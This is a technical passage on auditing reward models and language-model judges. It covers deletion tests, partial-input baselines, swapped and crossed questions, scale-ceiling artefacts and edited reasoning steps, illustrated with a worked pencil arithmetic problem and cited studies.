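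Machine translation provides a precedent in quality estimation, the task of scoring a translation without a reference translation. *Poor Man's Quality Estimation* (2023) describes a model whose scores had a 56.5% correlation with an automatic quality measure when it received both the source sentence and the translation, 55.5% with the translation alone, and 55.3% with the source alone. The paper concludes that the model cannot use the relationship between the two sentences, and it cites Sun and colleagues (2020) for the same narrow focus in other systems. That conclusion is likely, but near-equal figures don't prove it. The source alone was almost as good as the translation alone, perhaps because difficult sentences tend to get poor translations. If so, the two sentences contain much the same information about the score, and a model could read both and gain little.

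The closest example among recent reward models appears to be one without images rather than one without questions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B, a model that reads both images and text, on three sets of preferences about answers to questions on images. They also trained versions that saw only the text, and they tested both kinds with and without the images. This is the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly on test data from the same source as its training data:

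| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 91.4 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

The last row is a deletion test, which lowers the score by 2.8 points on average. A model trained without images scores only 1.2 points lower. So more than half of the loss from deletion isn't due to missing information, though the effect is far smaller than on ImageNet. The text alone is enough to rank most of these pairs. POVID's developers made the rejected answers by adding false details to good ones, and Li and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to penalise irrelevant description.

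These figures don't show that the models trained with images ignore them. To investigate that, Li and colleagues took test data from a different source and separated the pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly from those it got wrong. The ordinary reward model was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. This is better evidence because it concerns the ordinary model's own errors. Some of the gap may come from mislabelled pairs, which both models would get "wrong", but these are unlikely to explain all of it. Li and colleagues then used the text-only model during training to give more weight to pairs that can't be ranked from the text alone. Average accuracy on data from other sources rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

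Researchers have also retrained reward models without part of the response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that cutting the responses in the training data to 50% or 40% of their length made little difference to accuracy on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues found that removing the last half of the steps from the input eliminated most of the gain from selection for the smaller Skywork model. These results are compatible because the first half of a response may contain enough information to train a good reward model, while a reward model trained on complete responses depends on the end.

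### Making missing parts familiar to the evaluator

The other use of training prepares the audited model for missing parts, which avoids a separate baseline. Hase and colleagues do this with counterfactual training, and Brocki and Chung do it with masked images. Unlike ROAR, both methods require only one extra round of training, whatever explanations the auditor later tests.

The kind of damage a model sees in training seems to matter. Blacking out the least important pixels first should remove evidence against the predicted class, so the model's raw score for that class should rise at first. In Brocki and Chung's tests, it rose only after training with their mixture of single pixels and squares. After training with an existing technique that blanks out one random rectangle per image, the score fell immediately, just as it did with no such training. Similarly, an evaluator trained with random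 words missing may still be unprepared for the loss of the whole question.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, guard against this by limiting how much the auditor may remove. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the input. In the test, they remove a random selection of the parts that an explanation marks as important, never more than $\beta$ of the input. Because the training masks are random, they can't leak the label as ROAR's can.

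The F-Fidelity paper tested the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations, so that the correct order from best to worst was known. On a scale where −1 is perfect and +1 is fully reversed, F-Fidelity scored −0.60 for one type of explanation on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. Plain deletion scored +0.81 and ROAR +0.99, so both ranked the noisiest explanations near the top. For another type of explanation, F-Fidelity was perfect and the other two scored about −0.7. F-Fidelity's advantage is less certain for text, because plain deletion also got the order perfectly right on SST-2 film reviews with a small recurrent network.

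The limit can prevent an auditor from removing a whole question. Suppose an input has 200 tokens, 60 of them in the question, and the copy was trained with up to 10% of tokens missing. The auditor may then remove at most 20 tokens, a third of the question. The box size would remain in the input two times out of three, so an evaluator that depends heavily on it would usually give the same score. Raising the limit to 30% would let the auditor remove the whole question, but if the training removes tokens independently, it will almost never remove exactly those 60.

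Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained models to handle any amount of missing text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model whose original training already used a mask token, on 16 classification datasets. They left half of each batch intact and masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in the other half. Accuracy on intact text did not fall.

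Madsen and colleagues also checked whether masked inputs had become familiar to the models. When every token is masked, the input shows only the text's length, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models fell below this baseline, while models given the new training reached it. The researchers also used a statistical test to compare the models' internal states on masked inputs with those on held-out data randomly masked in the same way. Masked inputs passed consistently only after the new training. Madsen and colleagues note that such a test can reveal unfamiliar inputs but can never prove that inputs are familiar.

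The comparison with the most common class is worth borrowing, because it requires no training. If 80% of a set of responses are correct, an evaluator should get at least 80% of its verdicts right with the questions missing, since calling everything correct would achieve that. An evaluator that does worse may be reacting badly to the blank. (It might also have learned to expect fewer correct responses, which the auditor could check by adjusting the threshold between "correct" and "incorrect".)

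### When the training changes the behaviour under audit

Madsen and colleagues object that ROAR measures a substitute for the model of interest. Their own method avoids this problem only if the model trained to handle masks is the one in use. Developers who include blank questions in an evaluator's training before release can audit the same model they release. An outside auditor who fine-tunes a copy of a finished evaluator is again studying a substitute.

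The copy may differ from the original in the very dependence that the audit measures. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomly removing reference translations during training as one way to develop metrics that judge whether a translation preserves the meaning of the source. This is meant to change what the metric relies on. Training an evaluator with questions randomly removed could similarly make it rely more on the response, and the audit would then understate how much the original depends on the question.

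Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error, where the copy passes an audit that the original evaluator should fail. Fine-tuning usually includes intact examples with correctness labels, to preserve performance. Evaluator B ignores the question, so it gives high scores to answers that misread the question. Training on the correctness labels would penalise those scores and might teach the copy to read questions.

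An auditor can reduce this risk by training the copy to reproduce the original evaluator's scores on intact inputs instead of the true labels. Training would then not push B's copy to improve. Changing as little of the model as possible would also help. Li and colleagues' reward models end in a single linear layer that turns the last internal state into a score, so Cai and colleagues' head-only fine-tuning would apply directly. A new final layer can change the order of the responses, unlike Sridhar and colleagues' correction to a model's outputs, because it works with thousands of internal values rather than one score. If a new layer predicts correctness well with the questions missing, the internal states hold enough information from the response alone to do so, but the original layer may have used that information differently.

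The auditor should check that the copy and the original agree on intact inputs. Ordinary examples aren't enough, because two evaluators can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about misreadings. If the two also agree on misreadings and on questions with edited numbers, the copy is a more credible substitute. But by then the auditor has already tested the original on edited questions and may not need the copy.

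### Judges that an auditor cannot train

Many language-model judges are available only through a company's interface, so an outside auditor can't retrain them or replace their last layer. But Madsen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to follow instructions might cope with missing text if the prompt says that some content is redacted and shows how the gaps are marked. Such a note could make the gaps less confusing, but it could also change the judge's behaviour in other ways, as happened when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that an image was missing. The auditor would need a check like the comparison with the most common class to know whether the note had helped.

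Another option is to measure how much accuracy an evaluator loses when information is withheld. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three language-model judges check texts for errors, with and without the source material the texts were supposed to follow. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag, so chance is 0.5. On one benchmark, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but the cheapest and weakest judge with the source still beat the best judge without it.

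This is strong evidence that these judges use the source when they have it, which is useful to anyone deciding what to put in a judge's prompt. It doesn't show why the judges did so badly without the source. The text alone may have contained few clues to the errors, or the judges may have missed the clues it did contain. Training a partial-input baseline on the same text would help distinguish these explanations. If the baseline reached 0.70, the text contained clues that the judges missed.

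The value of each part also depends on the task. When Kumar and colleagues varied four parts of the input separately, the whole gain in the share of errors found came from the source. Showing the judge the question neither raised that share nor reduced false alarms. But the human annotators had marked errors with reference to sources, so this result is little evidence about whether a judge needs the question to grade a solution to a maths problem.

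A third option makes use of training without touching the judge. The auditor collects the judge's scores on many real question–response pairs and trains a separate model $s(y)$ to predict those scores from the response alone. This is a partial-input baseline with the judge's own score in place of the true label, so its result is about the judge and not just the data. With squared error, the best prediction is the average score over realistic questions, $\bar r(y)$, and the error of the trained model has two parts:

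$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(X,Y) - s(Y))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r(X,Y) \mid Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s(Y) - \bar r(Y))^2\big]$$

The variance term measures how much the judge depends on the question. The remaining term measures how far $s$ is from the average it should have learned. There is no blank term, because the judge is never given a blank. If the two pencil problems are equally common, $s$ should predict 0.5 for either response when it learns from evaluator A, with a squared error of 0.16. When it learns from B, it should predict 0.9 with no error.

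A poorly trained $s$ or a judge whose scores vary from run to run would exaggerate the dependence. The auditor can allow for both by training a second model of the same kind on the question and the response. If the second model predicts the judge's scores much better than $s$ does, the scores probably depend on the question. If it does no better, it may just have failed to learn how the judge uses the question, so this comparison is better at finding dependence than at ruling it out.

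The method also has the main weakness of conditional draws. If every response restates its question correctly, $s$ can predict the scores perfectly even if the judge always reads the question field.

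## Swapping and editing the question

When a response restates its question, the evaluator sees the question twice, and scores on ordinary question-response pairs can't show which copy it uses. Pairing the response with a different real question makes the two copies differ. This test doesn't change the evaluator or give it a blank question, and the auditor usually knows what score the new pair deserves.

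### The counterfactual attentiveness test

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues built a test on this idea for models that read two inputs together, such as a premise and a hypothesis. They rejected deletion because it can't distinguish inattention to the premise from a reaction to unfamiliar input.

Their counterfactual attentiveness test has four steps:

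1. Record the model's prediction for every pair in a labelled dataset.
2. Keep only the pairs for which the model predicts some relation between the two parts. In natural language inference, this means dropping the pairs it calls neutral.
3. Replace one part with its counterpart from a randomly drawn example.
4. Count how often the prediction changes, and average over five draws per pair.

A random premise is almost never related to the hypothesis, so the right label for the new pair is nearly always "neutral". The second step is needed because if a model had already answered "neutral", its answer should not change.

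Elazar and colleagues checked by hand whether the label should change, using 50 swapped pairs from each of ten datasets. It should have changed for every pair in six datasets, for 98% of pairs in two reading-comprehension datasets, and for 96% and 92% in two datasets of images with text. The 92% was for questions about photographs, where a question such as "What color are this person's shoes?" can easily fit another photograph.

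The random swap is a marginal draw, like those discussed earlier, but here the auditor knows which way the prediction should move. If the swap changes a deterministic model's prediction, the model must have used the premise's content. Deletion doesn't guarantee this, because a model can react to the blank itself, as evaluator B did.

Across the ten datasets, Elazar and colleagues found that whether models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. Some models did not use the strong shortcuts in their training data, but others did, so these results are more mixed than those Srikanth and Rudinger got from their hand-edited contexts. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, became more accurate but less attentive as its prompt included more worked examples. So if adding graded examples to a judge's prompt improves its agreement with human graders, that doesn't show that the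 judge now depends more on the question. Adding swapped pairs to the training data or the prompt often made models more attentive.

### Swaps that are too easy

After a swap, an evaluator is expected to label the response "incorrect". The auditor takes the responses that the evaluator accepts, pairs each with five other questions, and counts how often the evaluator rejects it. Like other marginal draws, these swaps expose evaluator B, which ignores the question, but rarely distinguish A, which checks the content, from C, which checks only the topic.

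Each half of a swapped pair is fluent and realistic, but the halves are often so badly matched that the evaluator can reject the pair without understanding it. An extreme example is PAWS, one of the ten datasets, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its paired sentences normally share most of their words whether or not they are paraphrases, but a randomly chosen partner shares hardly any. A model that only counted shared words would therefore change its prediction almost every time and appear fully attentive to its input.

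Training against random swaps could have the same weakness, because an evaluator can learn to reject them by topic. A related concern applies to the method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which was meant to make reward models pay more attention to what the prompt asks for. Lu and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and used the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder ranked good responses above stylistic rewrites of them up to 87.7% of the time, but its accuracy was near 50% at distinguishing responses that people had chosen from those they had rejected. Lu and colleagues conclude that the signal complements human preferences. The result also suggests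 that the signal mostly measures whether a response is on topic, as a misreading of the pencil problem would be.

### Reward gaps under other prompts

Reward models trained on preferences have no threshold between "correct" and "incorrect", so Mao and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Using QRM-Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and two of its training datasets, they computed this gap under the real prompt and under other prompts from the same dataset. With the other prompts, the gaps still centred on their original values.

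People chose the better response with the real prompt in mind, so a model that used the prompt should usually show a larger gap under that prompt than under a random one. This model did not, which is fairly strong evidence that its comparisons depend mostly on the responses, though not conclusive, because gaps could rise under some prompts and fall under others without shifting their centre.

This result is compatible with that of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who found that wrong prompts lowered reward scores by more than a standard deviation. The two studies used different models, but a single model could produce both results if a wrong prompt lowered the scores of both responses by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. Such a model would give off-topic responses lower scores but compare them as though there were no prompt. Not every reward model behaves this way, since shuffling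 the questions removed most of the benefit of selection for three of the four reward models in Xu and colleagues' study.

Mao and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a gap comes from the responses alone. They write the reward as a sum

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

where $r_2$ is the prompt-free reward, which is the same under every prompt, and $r_1$ is the prompt-related reward. An obvious candidate for $r_2(y)$ is the average score over the prompts that could have led to $y$, which is the $\bar r(y)$ of the earlier sections. Mao and colleagues reject it because it doesn't truly reflect the model's preference about the responses alone. One problem is easy to see. The averages for two responses run over different prompts, so any offset that belongs to the prompts fails to cancel.

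They split the gap instead. Let $\Delta r(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ be the gap under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. In words, once the prompt-free gap has been subtracted, the model should on average prefer neither response. Mao and colleagues derive this from a requirement that the prompt-related preference share no information with the preference that remains when the prompt is averaged out. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without any additional reward model.

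Suppose $y_1$ is the correct response to the pencil problem (19) and $y_2$ is the misreading (27). A reward model gives a gap of +3 under the original question and −1 under the version with 8 pencils per box. If the two versions have equal weight, the solution is $\Delta r_2 = 1$, because $\sigma(2) + \sigma(-2) = 1$. The part of the gap that doesn't depend on the question is 1 in favour of $y_1$. The original question raises the gap by 2 from there, and the edited question lowers it by 2.

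The weights come from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid y_1, y_2) \propto p(x)\, p(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$$

Mao and colleagues draw prompts at random and weight each by how likely it was to produce both responses. This avoids much of the trouble with conditional draws. If the generator misreads the box size 2% of the time in either direction, the original question produces the two responses with probability 0.98 × 0.02 and the second version with probability 0.02 × 0.98, so the two questions get equal weight. Either response alone would have given one question 49 times the weight of the other. A question about trains gets almost no weight.

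The result is different for the correct response and the slip (4 × 6 = 26), because both multiply by 6 and so nearly all the weight falls on the original question. With a single question, the equation gives $\Delta r_2 = \Delta r$, which makes the whole gap prompt-free. This is reasonable, since a reader can spot the slip without seeing the question.

In small constructed tests with biased data, the prompt-free gaps reflected the reward model's bias towards features of the response, while the prompt-related gaps captured preferences that generalise. To use this split in training, Mao and colleagues divided each batch of preference pairs into those with small and those with large prompt-free gaps, updated the reward model on the first group and saved the second for later. Reward models trained this way outperformed strong baselines in standard evaluations.

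They postpone the second group because they take a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice about the responses. That fits a preference for length or flattery, but not the slip, where the large gap is correct. The split measures how much a preference depends on the prompt, but a developer still has to decide how much it should.

### Prompts that change which response is best

A random prompt usually suits neither response, so it is often unclear which one the evaluator should prefer. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, avoid this by writing new prompts for existing responses. They took prompts from public datasets and had a pool of seven language models write four responses to each in clearly different styles, varying formality and length, among other things. A language model was then given all four responses together and wrote a separate prompt for each, designed to make that response the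 only right choice of the four.

One set, about the meaning of "armed robbery", pairs a terse, highly formal response with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty response with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. Two language models reviewed the results, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets from chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

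In this design, an evaluator that ignores the prompt scores exactly at chance. It picks the same response under all four prompts and is right under one, so it scores 25% on best-of-N. In comparisons of two responses it scores 50%, because the response it favours is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. No stylistic bias, however strong, can raise these scores. Among 24 reward models, the highest scores were 49.27% on best-of-N and 69.97% on pairwise comparisons. These models do use the prompt, but 49.27% is only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

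Some failures may have little to do with neglecting the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter judge that scored each response separately got 20.02%, which is below chance. The benchmark counts a judgment as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher than the other three, so ties count as failures, and a judge with only a few possible scores will produce many ties.

An evaluator can also take the prompt into account but have a preference of its own that outweighs it. Suppose it gives the terse definition 3 and the chatty one 5 when the prompt asks for a legal definition, and gives them 1 and 7 when the prompt is about teenagers. It picks the chatty response both times and gets one out of two right, as a prompt-blind evaluator would. But the chatty response leads by 2 under the legal prompt and by 6 under the teenage one, so the prompt clearly affects the comparison.

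Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and counted how often an evaluator ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings. Paraphrasing is a useful control for any test that edits the question, because an evaluator whose scores jump whenever the wording changes will also react to changes in meaning. An auditor who never tried a paraphrase could mistake that reaction for sensitivity to meaning.

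The benchmark's prompts differ mainly in the style they call for. The researchers verified the answers to the maths and coding problems in its reasoning section, so good results there would not show that an evaluator notices a wrong box size.

### Two questions crossed with two responses

For a mathematics evaluator, an auditor can combine the known labels of a swap with a much smaller edit. Take two questions that are nearly identical, $x_1$ with 6 pencils per box and $x_2$ with 8, and two responses, $y_1$ ending in 19 and $y_2$ ending in 27. Each response is right for one question and wrong for the other. Score all four combinations and compute

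$$I = r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2)$$

This is an interaction, meaning the part of the scores that remains after allowing for separate effects of the question and the response. If the score is a sum $a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$, as in the previous section, then $a$ and $b$ cancel and only the fit between question and response remains. Here are the results for the three evaluators and for a fourth, D, which likes the first response better and is more lenient under the second question but never checks whether they fit:

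| Evaluator | $r(x_1,y_1)$ | $r(x_1,y_2)$ | $r(x_2,y_1)$ | $r(x_2,y_2)$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (checks the content) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| B (ignores the question) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C (checks the topic) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D (separate preferences) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

An evaluator that ignores the question always gets exactly zero, however it scores the responses, because $r(x_1,y) = r(x_2,y)$ for each response $y$. But a zero doesn't show that an evaluator ignores the question, since C and D also get zero and both depend on the question in some way. Unlike a random swap, the crossed design doesn't let C pass, but this is because the two questions are similar, not because of the arithmetic. If $x_2$ were about trains and $y_2$ were its solution, C would get 1.6 too.

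The interaction $I$ equals $\Delta r(x_1) - \Delta r(x_2)$, the difference between two gaps, so it also works for preference-trained reward models and is related to the split that Mao and colleagues use. When the two questions have equal weight, the prompt-related gap is half of $I$. In the earlier example the gaps were +3 and −1, so $I = 4$ and the prompt-related gap is 2.

A positive interaction means that the evaluator favours the right pairings, so the auditor should average the signed values, not their absolute values. Suppose a judge's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation is 1. If the judge ignored the question, its average absolute interaction would still be about 0.8, while its average signed interaction would be close to zero.

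A positive interaction still doesn't prove that the evaluator follows the reasoning. An evaluator that only checks whether the numbers in a response appear in the question, the shortcut from the first section, would also give a positive value, since 6 appears only in $x_1$ and 8 only in $x_2$. To remove this clue, $x_1$ can state that a box holds 6 pencils and costs 8 dollars, and $x_2$ that it holds 8 pencils and costs 6 dollars. Both questions then contain the same numbers, so an evaluator that only matches numbers gives zero, while one that identifies which number is the box size still gives a positive value.

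The same approach can test whether an evaluator notices when a response uses the wrong operation. In a new version of the pencil problem, Maya takes one box of 6 and buys 4 more pencils, then gives away 5 as before. The response "6 + 4 = 10. 10 − 5 = 5. The answer is 5" is right for the new version but wrong for the original. Pairing each question with both solutions would supply the coherent but wrong responses that the six edits of Xu and colleagues lacked.

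Templates make such pairs easy to produce for arithmetic. For essays or medical advice, someone has to write them, and a language model that writes them can introduce other differences. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English dataset for testing judges in which a shared length setting unintentionally cut one model's invented answers to a few words. The truncated answers produced a statistically robust effect of 32 percentage points. In a crossed design, a truncated $y_2$ would score badly under both questions. The interaction subtracts that effect, but if the missing text included the box size, the evaluator could not match the response to its question.

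### How a limited scale creates false interactions

The separate effects of question and response cancel only if the evaluator can express them in full, and a judge that scores from 1 to 10 sometimes can't. Suppose a judge pays no attention to fit. It likes $y_1$ three points better than $y_2$ and gives two extra points under $x_2$, perhaps because that question is worded more casually. These are the scores it would give on an unlimited scale and on a ten-point one:

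| Pair | Unlimited scale | Ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, y_1$ | 9 | 9 |
| $x_1, y_2$ | 6 | 6 |
| $x_2, y_1$ | 11 | 10 |
| $x_2, y_2$ | 8 | 8 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1 |

The ceiling removes one point from a mismatched pair, so the judge appears to depend on fit. If the judge had scored $y_2$ higher instead, the ceiling would have lowered a matched pair and made the interaction negative. A ceiling can also hide real dependence. Without a ceiling, a judge that gives 13 to matched pairs and 10 to mismatched ones has an interaction of 6. With a ceiling of 10, all four scores become 10 and the measured interaction is zero.

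A limited scale can make one kind of dependence on the question look like another, but it can't create an interaction for an evaluator that ignores the question, because that evaluator still gives each response the same score under both questions. Nearly identical questions reduce this risk, since a judge has little reason to be more lenient under one than the other.

Rounding can have a similar effect. Scores of 7.2, 7.4, 7.4 and 7.6 have no interaction, but rounded to whole numbers they become 7, 7, 7 and 8, which have an interaction of 1. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found this problem in an audit of how language models rate people who combine several identities, such as a caste and a religion. They also define an interaction as a departure from the sum of the separate effects. They tested their method on 150 datasets built to contain no interactions.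 With continuous scores, the method wrongly reported 0.09 interactions per dataset. Rounding the answers to the questionnaire's scale created interactions and raised the error rate of every method they tried. Over many questions with varied scores, rounding errors tend to average out, whereas a ceiling always lowers the highest scores.

Studies of bias in judges often use the same subtraction, called difference-in-differences. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses it to test whether judges favour models from their own developer. It measures how much higher a judge scores those models than other judges do, then subtracts the same figure for unrelated models. For GPT-5.1 as the judge, the result was +0.169 in English and +0.263 in Chinese, even after excluding its scores for itself. This may well be real favouritism, but the upper limit of the scale could also produce a positive value without any favouritism.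 Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, other judges give the developer's models 7 and the unrelated models 9.5, and a generous judge scores everything one point higher where the scale allows. It gives them 8 and 10, so the increases are 1 and 0.5, and the difference of +0.5 looks like bias.

A judge may also use less of the scale than the prompt allows. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, and its pre-registered tests (fixed before the researchers saw the data) compare scores with those from control conversations. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.289, while a second, which rarely gave a zero, gave them 1.207. The average score over all turns was about 0.31 above the controls with the first judge but only 0.05 above with the second. Of the 24 comparisons, 7 changed sign between judges. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost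 identically (rank correlation 0.98).

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether earlier scores in the prompt influence a judge and found larger downward shifts where the original scores were near the top of a five-point scale. A ceiling effect may have contributed, but it was not a sufficient explanation, because scores away from the ceiling still fell by 0.227 on average (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343). An auditor who swaps or edits the question could likewise recompute $I$ without the cases near either end of the scale, though dropping cases because of their scores can itself introduce bias.

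Another check uses a Tobit model, which treats a score at the end of the scale as "at least this high" or "at most this low". *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to attitude ratings from people, where someone who chose 5 on a five-point scale might have held a stronger opinion than the scale allowed, and found no evidence that ceilings had hidden its effects. The method depends on an assumption about how the unobserved scores are distributed, and that assumption would need separate justification for a judge that mostly answers 8 or 9.

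Scores that are probabilities have a milder version of the problem, because they flatten out near 0 and 1. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews the use of difference-in-differences for limited outcomes, calls it problematic, and recommends alternatives, including logit models, which work with log-odds. Suppose a verifier's log-odds are 2 for $(x_1,y_1)$, 0 for $(x_1,y_2)$, 4 for $(x_2,y_1)$ and 2 for $(x_2,y_2)$. The interaction in log-odds is zero, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.88, 0.50, 0.98 and 0.88, and their interaction is 0.28. An auditor who can see the probabilities should therefore convert them to log-odds before subtracting.

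The most robust check is whether the evaluator's preferred response changes with the question, and it needs no statistical model. A ceiling, rounding or flattening can shrink the distance between two scores or make them equal, but it can't reverse their order. A judge that combines separate preferences for questions and responses, without regard to fit, will therefore never prefer $y_1$ under $x_1$ and $y_2$ under $x_2$, whatever the scale does to its scores. The ten-point example has a false interaction but no reversal, because $y_1$ wins under both questions, by 9 to 6 and by 10 to 8. Apart from random variation between runs, a strict reversal is evidence that the evaluator responds to the fit between question and response. The absence of a reversal is harder to interpret, because a strong preference for one response can outweigh a real effect of the question, as with the two definitions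 of armed robbery. It therefore helps to report both the average interaction and the share of cases in which the preferred response changes.

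## Removing, corrupting and resampling reasoning steps

Process reward models are trained mostly on unfinished solutions, so a solution with its ending removed is a normal input for them. A solution with its beginning removed is much more unusual, as a blank question is for most evaluators. Deleting steps can also change which score is correct, so a large change in score may not indicate a fault.

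### Cutting off the end or the beginning

Here is a longer pencil problem: "A box holds 6 pencils. Maya buys 4 boxes, gives away 5 pencils, finds 3 more, and divides the pencils equally between 2 drawers. How many go in each drawer?" The correct solution has five steps:

1. 4 × 6 = 24.
2. 24 − 5 = 19.
3. 19 + 3 = 22.
4. 22 ÷ 2 = 11.
5. The answer is 11.

The right score after a cut depends on what the score means. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the Skywork models estimate the probability of success at each step, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error. Suppose the generator gets each calculation wrong 10% of the time, never recovers from an error, and always copies its result correctly into the answer. The table shows what a perfect verifier of each type should give the correct solution, and a flawed one that goes wrong at step 4 with "22 ÷ 2 = 12":

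| Steps shown | Correct solution, chance of success | Correct solution, free of errors | Flawed solution, chance of success | Flawed solution, free of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2, two calculations remain, so the chance of success is 0.9², or 0.81. The two solutions are identical up to that point and should get the same score. Cutting off the end should therefore raise the flawed solution's score a great deal, and should lower the correct solution's score only if the verifier estimates the chance of success. (An outcome reward model should give either stump a score near zero, since it contains no answer, but has had little training on such inputs.)

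For a model that reads from left to right, this cut gives the same score that the model already gave after step 2 of the full solution. Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step, so when they removed the last half of the steps, they were choosing solutions by their halfway scores. Even a perfect verifier would choose less well that way. In this example, the generator gets 0.9⁴, or 66%, of its solutions right without selection. Given enough candidates, a perfect verifier could raise this to 100% using complete solutions but only to 81% using the first two steps, which is 45% of the gain. The three process reward models that Xu and colleagues tested kept between 10% and 60% of their gain, and nobody knows what a perfect verifier would have kept on the same problems.

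Cutting off the first two steps leaves "19 + 3 = 22" with no sign of where the 19 came from. A verifier could work out from the question that 19 is right and accept the step, or it could reject the step as unsupported, so the table has "1 or 0". Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, train models to reject such steps. They label a later step from the same solution as a bad next step, even if it is true, because it comes too early. A low score after this cut might therefore be correct, or it might be a reaction to the abrupt start.

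Rewriting the question avoids some of this. If Maya has 19 pencils in the new question, finds 3 more and divides them between 2 drawers, then steps 3 to 5 are a complete solution. If an evaluator scores them highly under this question and poorly under the original, the steps themselves are not the reason for the low score.

### Four ways to change a step

Besides deleting steps, an auditor can insert an error, paraphrase a step, or resample it, which means having the model that wrote the solution continue again from the same point. An evaluator that checks the logic should respond differently from one that responds to form, such as fluency, layout or length:

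| Change | If the evaluator checks the logic | If it responds to form |
|---|---|---|
| Delete early steps | Little change if it can supply the missing results, a fall if it requires them on the page | A fall if the start looks abrupt, otherwise little change |
| Insert an error | A sharp fall from that step on | Little change if the error reads smoothly |
| Paraphrase a step | No change | A change that follows the new wording |
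| Resample a step | A change only if the new step differs in correctness | Changes even among correct versions |

How the auditor inserts the error also matters. Suppose step 2 becomes "24 − 5 = 17" and everything else stays the same. Step 3 still starts from 19, so an evaluator that only checks whether each step uses the previous result will find a mismatch, but at step 3 instead of step 2. The answer is still 11, so an evaluator of final answers can reasonably leave its score unchanged.

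Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems when they make training data. They insert an error into a verified chain of reasoning, recompute every later step, and check that the false step doesn't follow from what came before it. The pencil solution would continue "17 + 3 = 20. 20 ÷ 2 = 10. The answer is 10." Every step except step 2 now follows from the one before, so an evaluator can only tell that the solution is wrong by checking the subtraction or knowing the answer. Scoring both versions would be a good test of Xu and colleagues' proposal that reward models mostly check consistency. If they are right, the score should drop much more for the version with the break than for the recomputed one.

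Resampling is a kind of conditional replacement, so the new step is one the generator might have written, but the auditor doesn't control its content. Suppose the generator rewrites step 4 twenty times, and 18 versions are correct and 2 are wrong. An evaluator that checks the logic should give the 18 correct versions similar scores and the 2 wrong ones lower scores. Large differences among the 18 would suggest that it responds to form. A strong generator makes few mistakes, so the auditor may need hundreds of samples to collect enough wrong steps, or may have to insert errors instead.

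### How evaluators respond to edited steps

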